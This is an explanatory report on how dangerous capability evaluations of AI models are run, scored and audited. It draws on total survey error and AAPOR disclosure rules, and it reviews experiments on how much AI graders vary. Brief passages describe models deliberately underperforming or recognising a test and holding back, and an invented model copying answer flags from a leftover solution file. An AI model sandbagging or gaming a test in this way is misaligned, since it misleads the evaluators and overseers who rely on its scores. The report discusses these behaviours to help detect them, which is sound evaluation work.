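# Process Records for Auditing Dangerous Capability Evaluations

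## How a dangerous capability evaluation is run and what it leaves on record

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. AI developers test their own models, and government institutes and independent organisations test them too. They use the results to decide whether a model has crossed a risk threshold and which safeguards it then needs.

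The result of a dangerous capability evaluation is usually a number, such as the share of hacking tasks a model solved. It depends on dozens of choices about how to word the instructions, how long to let the model work, what to count as a success and which results to include in the average. A process record is any record of how people designed, ran, graded and selected an evaluation, as distinct from its final score. Outsiders need at least some of these records to judge the score. Deciding which ones they need is much like a problem pollsters face with surveys, and survey research has a framework for it called total survey error, which researchers have begun to apply to AI.

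### What the results decide

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure for evaluating an existing model. The developer works out how the model could cause harm, then designs proxy tasks, which are safer stand-ins for the harmful act. Evaluators try to get the model to do these tasks. If the model can do them, the developer takes some action, such as withholding the model until the risk is addressed.

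Developers write the thresholds and the actions they trigger into policies. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model that reaches the "High" threshold until the company has sufficiently minimised the risks. At "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development. For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a goal.

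That rule came into play in 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. It also said it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. By September 1, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first model to do so. It had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and it planned to limit access to the most advanced cyber capabilities. By then OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

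Governments act on such tests as well. In June 2026, OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the Trump administration's request, and customers needed government clearance to use it, as Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported. The administration allowed a broad launch in July after further testing and meetings, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Laws including California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act also build on developers' own policies, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

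The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, did the testing in the GPT-5.6 case. Its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tests what AI models can do on their own in fields such as software engineering, scientific research and cyberattack. METR, a nonprofit, is best known for estimating the length of tasks an AI system can complete, measured by how long they take people. Apollo Research tests models for deception, including sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test.

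### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose an outside evaluator tests a new model, M, for its ability to attack computer systems. The example is invented, but its dimensions come from a real evaluation described in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026), a guide by staff of UK AISI, CAISI, METR and other organisations.

The evaluator begins with the claim that M can solve professional-level hacking exercises on its own, given the help a competent attacker would give it. M's developer has decided to apply stricter safeguards if M scores 40%, but has not specified how to calculate the score. The wording of the claim affects every later step. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes claims about what a model can do at its best, how two models compare, and how well safeguards hold. Testing M at its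 best requires the strongest setup that a capable user might build, while a comparison requires identical conditions, even if they suit one model badly. This step leaves a written protocol, which the evaluator holds.

The evaluator next selects the tasks, which are 40 "capture the flag" exercises. In each one, the model must break into a small system and find a hidden string of characters, the flag. The records from this step are the task files, the correct answers and the version number of the task set. Anyone can inspect them if the set is public, but only the evaluator can if it is private. There is a good reason to keep the set private, because a model that has seen the answers in training will score higher than it would on unseen tasks.

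The evaluator then writes the prompt, which contains M's instructions, and sets the temperature, which controls how random M's word choices are, and the reasoning effort, which controls how much M works through a problem before answering. Evaluators call the work of drawing out a model's best performance elicitation, and it takes trial and error. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends that evaluators tune on tasks they exclude from the final score and note each change, the reason for it and its effect. The evaluator should therefore have a file of the final settings and a list of the settings it tried and dropped. Any company hosting the model holds a third record, the details of how it serves the model. These details matter because hosts can serve the same model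 with materially different capabilities, for instance by compressing it to save computing power.

M also needs a scaffold, the prompts, tools and control loop that let a model act over many steps. This evaluation uses a simple loop called ReAct, in which the model reasons, runs a command, reads the result and repeats. M works inside an isolated computer with the usual hacking tools. The token budget, which limits how much text M may read and write in one attempt, is 2.5 million tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). The developer supplies a version of M without its usual safeguards, so that refusals will not hide what it can do. The evaluator keeps the scaffold's code and the budget setting, while the developer knows exactly which safeguards it switched off. The full text of M's instructions may also be split across several places. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026),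 in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, note that the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider can each contribute part of the instructions, which makes it hard to reconstruct what text the model received.

M's behavior varies between attempts, so it gets ten attempts at each task, 400 in all. Some variation remains even at temperature zero, partly because of how the provider batches requests. Each attempt produces a transcript containing the instructions, M's output, its tool calls and their results, times, and token counts. One transcript can be equivalent to dozens of pages, according to the AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, so nobody is likely to read all 400. The evaluator holds the transcripts but may lack the model's reasoning traces, the text in which it works through each problem, because developers control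 access to them. OpenAI has made these traces available to METR and Apollo Research in evaluations since GPT-5.

Grading M is easy because a program checks whether the string M submitted matches the flag. Someone still has to decide how many guesses M gets, and the evaluation that Dubois and colleagues describe set no limit. Tasks without a single right answer, such as writing a plan for an attack, need a human expert or another AI model to grade them using a written scoring guide, called a rubric. For these tasks, Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include the material the grader received, the rubric and the grader's decision, because graders can be inconsistent and rubrics can be wrong. These records normally stay with the evaluator.

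Now the evaluator has 400 passes and failures and must turn them into one figure. Say that M solved 8 tasks on all ten attempts, 12 tasks on one attempt in ten, and the other 20 never. Two common ways of adding this up give:

- Mean score: (8 × 10 + 12 × 1) / 400 = 92 / 400 = 23%
- pass@10: (8 + 12) / 40 = 20 / 40 = 50%

The mean score is the share of attempts that succeeded. The second measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over the tasks. For a task with c successes in n recorded attempts, the standard estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items out of a. With k = 5, the estimate for each of the 12 hard tasks is one half, and M's score is 35%. With k = 1, the score equals the mean.

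The same 400 attempts therefore put M well under the developer's 40% line by one measure and well over it by the other. Which figure is right depends on the claim. An attacker who can retry at little risk needs only one success, so pass@k is the closer measure for that threat. OpenAI suggests that reports also give the expected cost of a success. On a task that M solves once in ten attempts, an attacker would need ten attempts on average, or at most 25 million tokens, which a well-funded group might consider cheap. The evaluator has the record of this step, which is a short piece of analysis code.

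The evaluators then publish the result: "M solved 23% of 40 professional-level hacking tasks." A reader cannot tell from this that M solved half of the tasks at least once. Real reports often give more detail. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. They reported that the model reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, within a limit of 100 million tokens. They also disclosed that they had disabled safeguards on the closed American models in the comparison. These details include the number of attempts, the token budget, the average result and whether any attempt succeeded, but not the scaffold, the prompt or the reasoning effort.

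### Three layers of record

The records of an evaluation can be grouped by when they are created. Before the run, evaluators record the settings, which are the protocol, tasks, prompt, temperature, scaffold, and budget. These records are short, and evaluators could easily publish most of them, except for private tasks and safeguard details. During the run, the software logs the transcripts and the grader's output. These logs are large, and they can be dangerous because a successful transcript may contain a working attack.

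After the run, evaluators decide, among other things, whether to leave out or regrade attempts and which run to report. No software automatically records the reasons for these decisions, so somebody has to write them down. The step can be as small as the one line of code that removes incomplete runs before the analysis in Dubois and colleagues' worked example. They advise that whether to exclude such logs should depend on the aims of the analysis, which is sensible, but two careful people may then choose differently.

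A few such choices would move M's score by several points. Suppose that 40 of the 400 attempts broke off when a server failed, all of them on tasks that M never solved. The score stays at 23% if the evaluator counts these attempts as failures, and rises to 92 / 360, or 25.6%, if the evaluator drops them. Suppose also that a staff member reads some transcripts and finds that on one of the eight "easy" tasks M copied the flag each time from a solution file that the task's author had left on the machine. If the evaluator counts those ten successes and the 40 broken attempts as failures, the score falls to 82 / 400, or 20.5%.

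The choice of which run to report can matter more. The evaluator may have tried M a month earlier with a cruder scaffold and got 15%. Reporting the later run is reasonable if the aim is to show M at its best. But if there were nine earlier runs and the evaluator reported the highest score, part of that score would be luck, and a reader couldn't tell this from the settings or logs of the reported run. This is why the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants evaluators to label every log as belonging to a debugging run, a development run or the final test.

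### Two directions of error

A dangerous model can be judged safe if its evaluation score is too low. Barnett and Thiergart note that developers assume, usually without saying so, that a model is probably safe to release if evaluators cannot make it do well on the proxy tasks. The inference fails if the evaluators did not try hard enough, if the model refused the task, lacked a tool or ran out of tokens, or if the grader marked good work as wrong. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, that led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%.

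A model can score too high if it looks up the answers, or if it exploits a flaw in the test and gets credit for work it did not do. The inflated score can then block a safe model or trigger needless safety measures. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra safety checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. That disruption may be justified if the model really is Critical, but otherwise defenders would lose a useful tool without anyone being safer.

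The two errors call for different evidence. A genuine success proves that the model can do the task under the given settings, so an auditor who doubts a high score should read the transcripts of the successes and look for shortcuts. OpenAI was concerned that Astra, which scored 100% on a public test of exploit writing called ExploitBench, might have seen the answers before. The company built a second set from 20 flaws disclosed more recently, and had experts test the model against a hardened browser and operating system. A failure proves only that the model did not succeed with that scaffold, budget and prompt, so an auditor needs both the transcripts of the failures and the history of the elicitation to see how much the evaluator tried before giving up.

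Both errors can occur in one score and nearly cancel out. If M's evaluator drops the 40 broken attempts and stops counting the ten copied flags as successes, the mean is 82 / 360, or 22.8%, compared with 23% before the corrections.

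## Total survey error and its counterpart for AI evaluations

Errors can cancel out in surveys as well. A poll that misses many young people and has a badly worded question can still come close to the right answer by luck. Researchers using the total survey error framework therefore list every source of error in an estimate and consider them together. Work on the framework began in the 1940s, according to Salganik's *The total survey error framework*. *Total survey error* (Groves and Lyberg, 2010) calls it the central organizing structure of the field.

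### How the framework divides error

An estimate's error is the gap between the estimate and the true value. Salganik asks readers to imagine running the same survey 1,000 times. The 1,000 estimates would scatter around an average. Variance measures the scatter, and bias is the distance between that average and the truth. If y is the estimate, v is the true value and E[·] is the average over repetitions, then:

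E[(y − v)²] = Var(y) + (E[y] − v)²

The left side is the mean squared error. It equals the variance plus the squared bias, and its square root gives a typical error in the same units as the estimate.

A larger sample reduces the variance but usually does not change the bias. M scored 23% on 40 hacking exercises, solving some every time and half of them never. If the exercises were a random draw from a large stock of similar ones, the score would have a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of 6.2 percentage points. Suppose also that the evaluator's crude scaffold lowers M's score by ten points compared with the scaffold a competent attacker would build. The typical total error is then √(6.2² + 10²), or 11.8 points. With four times as many exercises, the standard error would halve to 3.1 points, but the typical total error would fall only to 10.5. The evaluator would reduce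 the error much more by spending the money for extra exercises on a better scaffold instead.

Salganik warns against focusing only on bias, since a procedure with a small bias and a small variance can come closer to the truth than an unbiased one with a large variance. A test made of five perfectly realistic attacks could easily give a less accurate result than one made of 200 slightly artificial exercises.

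The framework also sorts errors by where they arise. Robert Groves and co-authors set out one influential version in 2009. It separates measurement, which concerns what researchers learn from each person, from representation, which concerns whom they learn it from. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) restates this version before adapting it to social media.

Suppose a pollster wants to know what adults in France think about online privacy. On the measurement side, the questions may fail to capture that attitude, which is a validity problem. Even if they do capture it, people may misremember or give the answer that sounds respectable, which is measurement error in the narrow sense. Staff may later introduce processing error when they sort written answers into categories or clean the data.

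On the representation side, coverage error arises when the list the pollster draws names from omits some adults or includes business telephone numbers. Sampling error arises because the pollster contacts only some of the people on the list. Researchers accept this error because asking everyone would cost too much. Nonresponse error arises if the people who decline to answer differ from those who agree. Pollsters try to correct for such gaps by giving some answers more weight than others, and adjustment error arises when those weights are wrong.

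In principle, researchers could estimate every component of error and add them up. Groves and Lyberg note that most surveys don't, because the studies needed to produce the estimates are too burdensome. They see the framework's lasting value in helping researchers balance costs against errors when designing a survey. *Introducing the Total Survey Error framework* (Pennay, 2014) similarly describes it as a guide to trade-offs in spending. So even in survey research, the framework serves more as a checklist than as a way to calculate total error.

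### What the margin of error leaves out

The margin of error in news reports of a poll usually covers only sampling error. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) measured how much error this margin leaves out by comparing 4,221 polls with election results. The polls came from the last three weeks of 608 US state-level elections for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014.

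A poll of 800 people usually has a reported margin of ±3.5 points, which implies a typical error of about 1.8 points. In practice, the typical error was about 3.5 points, roughly twice as large. Intervals that should have contained the election result 95% of the time did so for 88% of presidential polls, 74% of polls for governor and 73% of Senate polls.

Part of the excess was additional variance. Polling organisations weight their answers, which makes estimates less stable, but often calculate the margin of error as if they had not. Polls of the same election also tended to miss in the same direction, by about two points on average. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest that this is because pollsters have trouble reaching the same groups of people and use similar rules to guess who will vote. Averaging several polls does not remove an error that they all share. Over all the elections, the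 misses centred on zero and did not consistently favour either party, so the overall average hid the shared errors in individual elections.

Evaluators can't borrow the factor of two as a constant. In a comment on *Survey Statistics* (2026), a blog post about the study, a reader objected that bias doesn't typically scale with sample size. Huge opt-in surveys can have tiny margins of error and large total errors, while small, careful ones do better. A study co-author agreed that treating the factor as a general rule would be problematic.

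Whether an error counts as bias or variance also depends on whether one considers a single evaluator or several. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues counted consistent differences between polling firms as variance, although for any one firm such a difference is a fixed bias. Similarly, if ten evaluators tested M with ten different scaffolds, the scaffolds' effects would show up as scatter in their scores. An evaluator who used only one scaffold could not detect its effect by repeating the test.

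The polling study could compare polls with election results, but dangerous capability evaluations mostly have no known true answer for comparison. Evaluators can estimate variance by repeating a test, but to find bias they need evidence from outside the test, such as results from a stronger scaffold or an expert's judgment of what the model produced. They often have to look for bias in the process records instead.

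### Paradata and the rules for reporting

Survey researchers use the term "paradata" for data about the data collection process. *Paradata* (Felderer, Birg and Kreuter, 2014) credits Mick Couper with coining the term in a 1998 lecture in Dallas, and gives timestamps and mouse movements in web surveys as examples. *Paradata in Survey Research* (West, 2011) adds the number of calls made to each case and the length of the interview. Couper first used the word for data that the survey software generated automatically. Others later extended it to cover material such as interviewers' notes on a neighbourhood, and *Survey Paradata* (Nicolaas, 2011) found no agreed definition.

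An evaluation's transcripts, token counts and timings are paradata in Couper's original sense, but an evaluator's reasons for dropping an attempt are paradata only in the wider sense.

Paradata help researchers control quality while a survey is still running, and can also reveal misconduct. *Total Survey Error in Practice* (Biemer, de Leeuw and colleagues, 2017) covers the use of geographic data to detect falsified interviews.

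The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for survey researchers, has turned part of this record-keeping into a standard. Under AAPOR's *Standard Definitions* (2023), first issued in 1998, every case in a sample gets a final outcome code. The codes fall into four groups:

- interviews, complete or partial
- eligible cases without an interview, such as refusals and people whom nobody could reach
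- cases of unknown eligibility, such as an address where nobody established whether anyone lives
- ineligible cases

In 2025 AAPOR issued a separate guide, *Standard Definitions for Establishment Surveys* (2025), for surveys of organisations such as businesses.

The codes matter because researchers can calculate a response rate in several defensible ways, and AAPOR defines six. Suppose a sample of 1,000 addresses yields 400 complete interviews, 50 partial ones, 250 refusals and non-contacts, 200 cases of unknown eligibility and 100 ineligible addresses. The strictest definition counts only complete interviews and treats all the unknown cases as eligible, which gives 400 / 900, or 44%. The most generous also counts partial interviews and excludes the unknown cases, which gives 450 / 700, or 64%. A reader who has the five counts can calculate either rate. AAPOR also cautions that a response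 rate alone cannot establish whether a survey has nonresponse error, or how much.

The same idea would work for M, whose 400 attempts consist of 82 genuine successes, 10 copied flags, 268 failures and 40 broken attempts. With those four counts, a reader can calculate every version of the mean score in the example, from 20.5% to 25.6%, and decide which to believe. Separate codes for failures in which M refused, gave up or ran out of tokens would also help the reader judge whether M had a fair chance.

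AAPOR's disclosure rules go further than outcome codes. AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which members amended in June 2026, obliges researchers to disclose enough for others to review and verify their claims independently. Twelve items are due when the results come out, and further materials within 30 days of a request. AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) lists the twelve. Several have obvious counterparts in AI evaluation:

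- who sponsored the research and who conducted it
- the exact wording of the questions, any earlier text that might influence the answers, and the instructions to interviewers
- how researchers defined the population and chose the sample
- the number of people who coded content, and how well they agreed if anyone calculated it
- which data researchers excluded or replaced, and what quality checks they made

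AAPOR requires researchers who made no quality checks to say so. This rule is useful because readers otherwise can't tell an unreported check from one that never happened. The 2026 revision of AAPOR's rules also requires researchers to say which tasks they gave to AI and how people checked the output. At the same time, AAPOR dropped its fixed five-year review cycle to keep up with AI (AAPOR, 2026).

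Some items do not carry over easily to AI evaluations because evaluators have reason to keep some tasks private. The rule that some materials need only be shared on request partly solves this problem, if the evaluator may choose who can request them.

### Matching errors to records

Other researchers have extended the framework beyond surveys. In Biemer and colleagues' book, a chapter by Yuli Patrick Hsieh and Joe Murphy on "total Twitter error" divides errors in studies of Twitter posts into coverage, query and interpretation errors. Sen and colleagues extended the framework to online traces in general, such as posts, likes and searches. They went through each step of such a study, matched each error to its survey equivalent where one existed, and named a new error where none did.

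One of their examples is a study that measures approval of a US president from online searches. A researcher who collects every search containing "Trump" will also get searches about playing a trump card, and will miss people who typed "the president". The researcher can filter out the unwanted searches fairly easily later, but can only get the missing ones by collecting the data again. Similarly, an evaluator can always discard a record from an evaluation log but can't recover one that nobody kept.

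*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) names its Total Evaluation Error (TEE) method after total survey error. TEE splits the variance of an AI evaluation by source, such as prompts and graders. It concerns reliability, meaning how much a score would change if the evaluator had made other reasonable choices. Whether the graders are correct and whether the tasks measure the right thing are questions of validity, which Messing leaves to outside evidence.

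A full counterpart to total survey error needs both. The table gives the directions of bias for an evaluator who wants to know the most that a capable attacker could get out of the model.

| Survey error | Equivalent in a capability evaluation | Likely direction of bias | Process record that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Tasks that omit hard parts of the real attack, or whose answers appeared in the training data | Too high | Written claim; task files; dates when the tasks became public |
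| Measurement error: question wording | Prompt variants | Too low if the evaluator tried only one | Full text the model received; score for each variant |
| Measurement error: interviewer and setting | Scaffold and tools | Too low | Scaffold code; tool errors in the transcripts |
| Measurement error: too little effort to get an answer | Elicitation effort, including the token budget | Too low | List of settings tried and dropped; share of attempts that hit the limit |
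| Measurement error: unstable answers | Sampling settings such as temperature; differences in how a host serves the model | Mostly random; too low if the settings suit the model badly | Settings; host and model version; result of each attempt |
| Measurement error: false answers | Cheating; deliberate underperformance | Too high for cheating; too low for underperformance | Transcripts and reasoning traces |
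| Processing error | Grader disagreement; scoring bugs | Either | Rubric; material the grader saw; decisions of a second grader |
| Coverage error | Kinds of task missing from the set, such as those that no program can grade | Either | List of tasks considered and rejected, with reasons |
| Sampling error | Too few tasks or attempts | None, because the error is random | Number of attempts and successes on each task |
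| Nonresponse error | Refusals; attempts that broke off | Too low if they count as failures; either if the evaluator drops them | Outcome code for every attempt |
| Adjustment error | Task weights; exclusions; choice between the mean and pass@k | Either | Analysis code; score under each alternative |
| No standard equivalent | Aborted and unreported runs | Towards the result the evaluator prefers | List of every run started, with the reason for stopping or omitting it |

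An ordinary confidence interval covers sampling error and perhaps some of the error from unstable answers, but none of the other errors in the table.

Some placements are debatable. Messing counts a change of scaffold as a change of prompt, which makes sense when the aim is to average over both. The scaffold has its own row here because changing it can lower a model's score far more than rewording the prompt can, and because a reader needs different records to check it. Refusals could also go under false answers, since a model that declines a task may well be able to do it. They are under nonresponse here so that they are counted separately. Messing, for example, dropped three refusals from an analysis of a safety benchmark and reported the number.

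In a comparison between two models, a weak scaffold might hurt both equally, so the directions in the table would not all apply.

### How far the analogy holds

A pollster can say who the adults of France are, but nobody has a list of all professional-level hacking tasks. *Validity*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on AI measurement, points out that benchmark makers often use whatever material is at hand. M's standard error of 6.2 points treated its 40 exercises as a random sample, which they were not. If the claim covers only those 40, the standard error is less than one point, because M's results on each exercise hardly vary between attempts. An evaluator who treated the 400 attempts as independent draws would get 2.1 points, which is wrong both for a claim about the 40 exercises and for one about the wider set of tasks. Messing cites guidance from the US standards agency NIST that distinguishes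 accuracy on a benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of possible questions.

Pollsters face a similar problem when they survey internet volunteers, who are not a random sample. AAPOR lets researchers report precision for such samples only if they define the measure and describe the model and assumptions behind it. Otherwise they must state that they give no measure of precision. Evaluators could adopt this rule almost unchanged. M's evaluator would report the small standard error for the 40 exercises and either justify a wider one or decline to give one.

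Adding more tasks would not solve this problem. The Stanford chapter describes a coding benchmark with items taken from a popular tutorial site. Its scores barely change from run to run, but the highest-scoring models are those trained on the site, so the benchmark measures memorization. Evaluators can therefore still describe and argue about coverage and validity, even though they cannot calculate them from the scores.

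Survey researchers mostly estimate averages and shares. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities have the harder problem of estimating a maximum, because an attacker will use the best setup available. A setup s is a particular prompt, scaffold and budget, and μ(s) is the model's expected score under it. Evaluators want to know the largest μ(s) among all the setups the attacker could build, but they try only a few and report the best score.

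The highest score can understate the danger, because an attacker may be able to build a better setup than any the evaluator tried. More attempts with the same setup won't address this shortfall; only more or better elicitation will. The score can also be too high because of luck, which the evaluator can remove by rerunning the winning setup on new tasks. TEE treats prompts as random draws and estimates an average over them, which suits a comparison between models better than a test against a danger threshold.

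Mean squared error still makes sense with the new target, as long as somebody has defined that target. Smith (2011) similarly argued in *Refining the Total Survey Error Perspective* that the survey framework should cover only differences between true and measured values, or else change its name to "total survey measurement variation". By that standard, a gap between M's scores under two scaffolds is variation rather than error until the claim specifies what the attacker can build. The cruder scaffold's score may be right for a claim about an amateur with public tools, but it is an underestimate for a claim about a well-funded team.

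Survey respondents can cheat or answer carelessly too. AAPOR expects researchers to describe how they dealt with people who rushed through the questions or gave the same answer all the way down the page, and how they screened out bots and fabricated profiles. Respondents also know they are being studied and may adjust their answers to look good. Sen and colleagues contrast them with people who leave traces online, who usually don't know that anyone is studying them. The framework can therefore treat both cheating and test recognition as measurement error.

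The main difference from a poll is that all 400 attempts come from one model, M. In a poll, one person's lie has little effect on the total, and different people's lies may partly offset each other. If M recognises the test and holds back, it may do so on every attempt, and the whole effect is bias. But evaluators can watch M work, while pollsters can't watch a respondent remember. A transcript will often show clearly that M copied a flag. It is weaker evidence about whether M recognised the test, since M may do so without writing anything about it. Evaluators can still follow the survey rule of reporting which checks they made, but they shouldn't count on a larger sample to reduce these errors.

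Finally, an evaluator may be able to rerun a test overnight, whereas a pollster seldom has the money to repeat a national survey until it gives the result the client wants. Total survey error describes a single survey and has no category for surveys that the researcher discarded. If ten runs differ only by chance and their scores are roughly normally distributed, the highest score is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. For M, on the same 40 exercises, that is little more than one point. But if the evaluator also changes the scaffold or the grader between runs, and scores vary with a standard deviation of five points, the highest of the ten will on average be nearly eight points above the mean.

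Cheap repetition also helps evaluators estimate error. A pollster can't ask someone the same question ten times and get ten independent replies, because people remember what they have just answered, but M can start each attempt afresh. Estimating the separate components of error is too expensive for most surveys, and it therefore costs much less for many AI evaluations. An evaluator can also change one setting and measure how far the score moves.

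A reader can tell such an experiment from a search for a flattering score only if the evaluator extends AAPOR's practice from cases to runs by giving each run an outcome code when it ends, whether or not anyone plans to publish it. If an evaluator tested M nine times before the reported run, the list of runs would have ten lines. Each line would give the date, setup and score, and the lines for the nine unreported runs would also give the reason each was left out.

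## Messing's 2026 experiments on prompts, sampling settings and graders

Messing measured how much a score changes when an evaluator uses a different AI grader, prompt wording, or sampling setting such as temperature. The statistics behind TEE come from generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book on behavioral measurement.

When three teachers each mark the same 20 essays, the marks vary because some essays are better than others, some teachers are stricter, and one teacher may like an essay that the other two dislike. Generalizability theory first estimates how much each source contributes to this variation. It then predicts how stable the average mark would be with more essays or more teachers, a step called a decision study. TEE does the same for AI evaluations, with AI models in place of the teachers.

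### A score as a sum of effects

TEE treats every single score as an overall average plus a number of departures from it:

score = average + item + prompt + temperature + grader + interactions + remainder + repetition noise

An item is a single thing that receives a score. Its effect is positive if it is easy and negative if it is hard. The prompt effect is how much one wording raises or lowers the scores of all items, and the temperature and grader effects are defined the same way.

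An interaction is an effect specific to a pair of factors. For example, a grader that looks normal on average might be strict about drug questions and lenient about hate speech, which is an item-by-grader interaction. TEE includes five interactions: item with prompt, item with temperature, item with grader, prompt with temperature, and prompt with grader. The remainder is variation specific to one combination of item, prompt, temperature and grader. Repetition noise is the difference between the results of two identical calls to the same model.

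The equation can describe the graders or the tested models, but only one at a time. In a study of graders, an item is a question plus a model's answer, and the prompt is the instruction to the grader. A multiple-choice test with an answer key has no grader, so the tested model takes the grader's place in the equation, and the prompt is the instruction to the tested model. A finding that prompts hardly matter may therefore apply only to the grader's prompt.

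Messing treats items and prompts as samples from a larger set, since a test designer could have written different ones, but treats graders and temperatures as deliberate choices. The grader term therefore measures how much a result depends on the particular panel of graders, not how much AI graders differ in general.

### Errors that more items cannot remove

An evaluator normally reports the average of all the scores. With N items, V wordings of the prompt, G graders and R repetitions at one temperature, the variance of that average is:

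Var(average) = item/N + prompt/V + grader/G + (item × prompt)/(NV) + (item × temperature)/N + (prompt × temperature)/V + (item × grader)/(NG) + (prompt × grader)/(VG) + remainder/(NVG) + repetition/(NVGR)

Each name on the right stands for the variance of that effect, and × marks an interaction. Adding items shrinks every term with N in its denominator. The grader's variance has only G in its denominator, so adding items does not change it.

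Suppose M, the invented model from the earlier examples, writes 100 attack plans, and an AI grader scores each plan from 0 to 100 against a rubric. M averages 33, and the developer will apply stricter safeguards if the average reaches 40. The table uses invented variances, in squared points. The evaluator uses only one prompt and one temperature, so the table counts the temperature interactions in the item and prompt rows.

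| Source | Variance of the effect | 100 plans, 1 grader | 400 plans, 1 grader | 100 plans, 4 graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 400 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Item × prompt | 100 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Item × grader | 300 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Remainder and repetition noise | 400 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Prompt | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Grader | 16 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Prompt × grader | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Variance of the average | | 36 | 27 | 15.75 |
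| Standard error, in points | | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.0 |

The usual standard error is the scatter of the marks divided by the square root of the number of items. It includes only the first four rows, because the last three shift every mark by the same amount and so add no scatter. With 100 plans it is √12, or 3.5 points, which gives a 95% interval from 26.2 to 39.8. That whole interval is just below the line at 40, so M appears to be under it. The full standard error of 6.0 points gives an interval from 21.2 to 44.8, which includes 40.

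With 400 plans, the usual standard error halves to 1.7 points, but the full standard error falls only to 5.2. With unlimited plans, the full standard error would still be √24, or 4.9. The usual interval becomes more misleading as the test grows because it keeps narrowing around a score that one strict or lenient grader has shifted. Having four graders each read the original 100 plans also takes 400 gradings, but lowers the full standard error to 4.0.

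The last three rows matter less in a comparison between two models. If the same grader marks both with the same prompt, its strictness lowers both averages and cancels out in the difference. It does not cancel out when a developer compares M with a fixed score, such as a risk threshold. Generalizability theory has separate formulas for these two kinds of decision.

### Planning a better test from a small one

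The example assumed known variances, but a real evaluator has to estimate them from a pilot. Messing recommends a pilot with at least 30 items, three wordings, two graders and three repetitions, or 540 calls. Software then fits the equation to the pilot's scores. In the decision study, the evaluator puts other values of N, V, G and R into the variance formula and compares the resulting standard errors with the costs.

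In 1,000 simulated evaluations, the decision study picked the most useful change 98% of the time. When Messing broke the model's assumptions in five ways, the projected variances were never off by more than 9% on average. The intervals are less dependable when a design has only a few wordings or graders. With three wordings, intervals that should contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 80–90% of the time. The parametric bootstrap, which simulates the data many times from the fitted model, corrects this with little extra computation.

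So an evaluator can use a pilot to decide fairly reliably whether to spend more money on items or on graders. A pilot is a weaker basis for a precise margin of error, which a developer near a threshold would want.

### The safety experiment

Messing's clearest evidence about graders comes from AILuminate, an MLCommons benchmark that tests whether a model's answers are safe across 12 hazard categories, including hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Messing asked GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek Chat v3.1 three questions from each category. This produced 144 answers, or 141 without the three refusals.

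Three AI graders then judged whether each answer was safe, using five wordings of their instructions and three temperatures. They repeated every combination eight times, for a total of 141 × 5 × 3 × 3 × 8 = 50,760 gradings.

The choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average. Differences between items within a category contributed 20.8%, the item-by-grader interaction 16.7%, and the prompt-by-grader interaction 12.4%. Every other source contributed less than 5%. The three terms involving graders add up to about 73%.

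Wording on its own contributed less than 0.5%, and temperature was also negligible. The wording of a grader's instructions still matters, because the prompt-by-grader interaction contributed 12.4%. This means that the same change of wording affected different graders differently, and these shifts largely cancelled out across the panel. They can't cancel out when an evaluator uses a single grader, so the choice of wording could noticeably change that evaluator's result.

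An earlier version of the paper reported the item-by-grader interaction as 44% for the same design. That figure was a share of the variance of a single score, whereas the latest version reports shares of the variance of the average. In the invented example, the item-by-grader interaction is 25% of the variance of a single mark but only 8% of the variance of the average with one grader, while the grader effect rises from 1% to 44%. Anyone who quotes such a share needs to say which variance it refers to.

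About 94% of the verdicts were "safe", and most items were clear cases. The disagreement was concentrated in the borderline 6%, where graders differed over whether a refusal was adequate. This may reflect a gap in the definition of a safe answer as much as a weakness of the graders. If so, a clearer rubric might remove some of the disagreement more cheaply than extra graders would, though the experiment did not test this. The remainder term also differed a lot between categories. It was 0.001 for specialised advice and 0.033 for sex crimes, so one overall figure for disagreement would not describe either category well.

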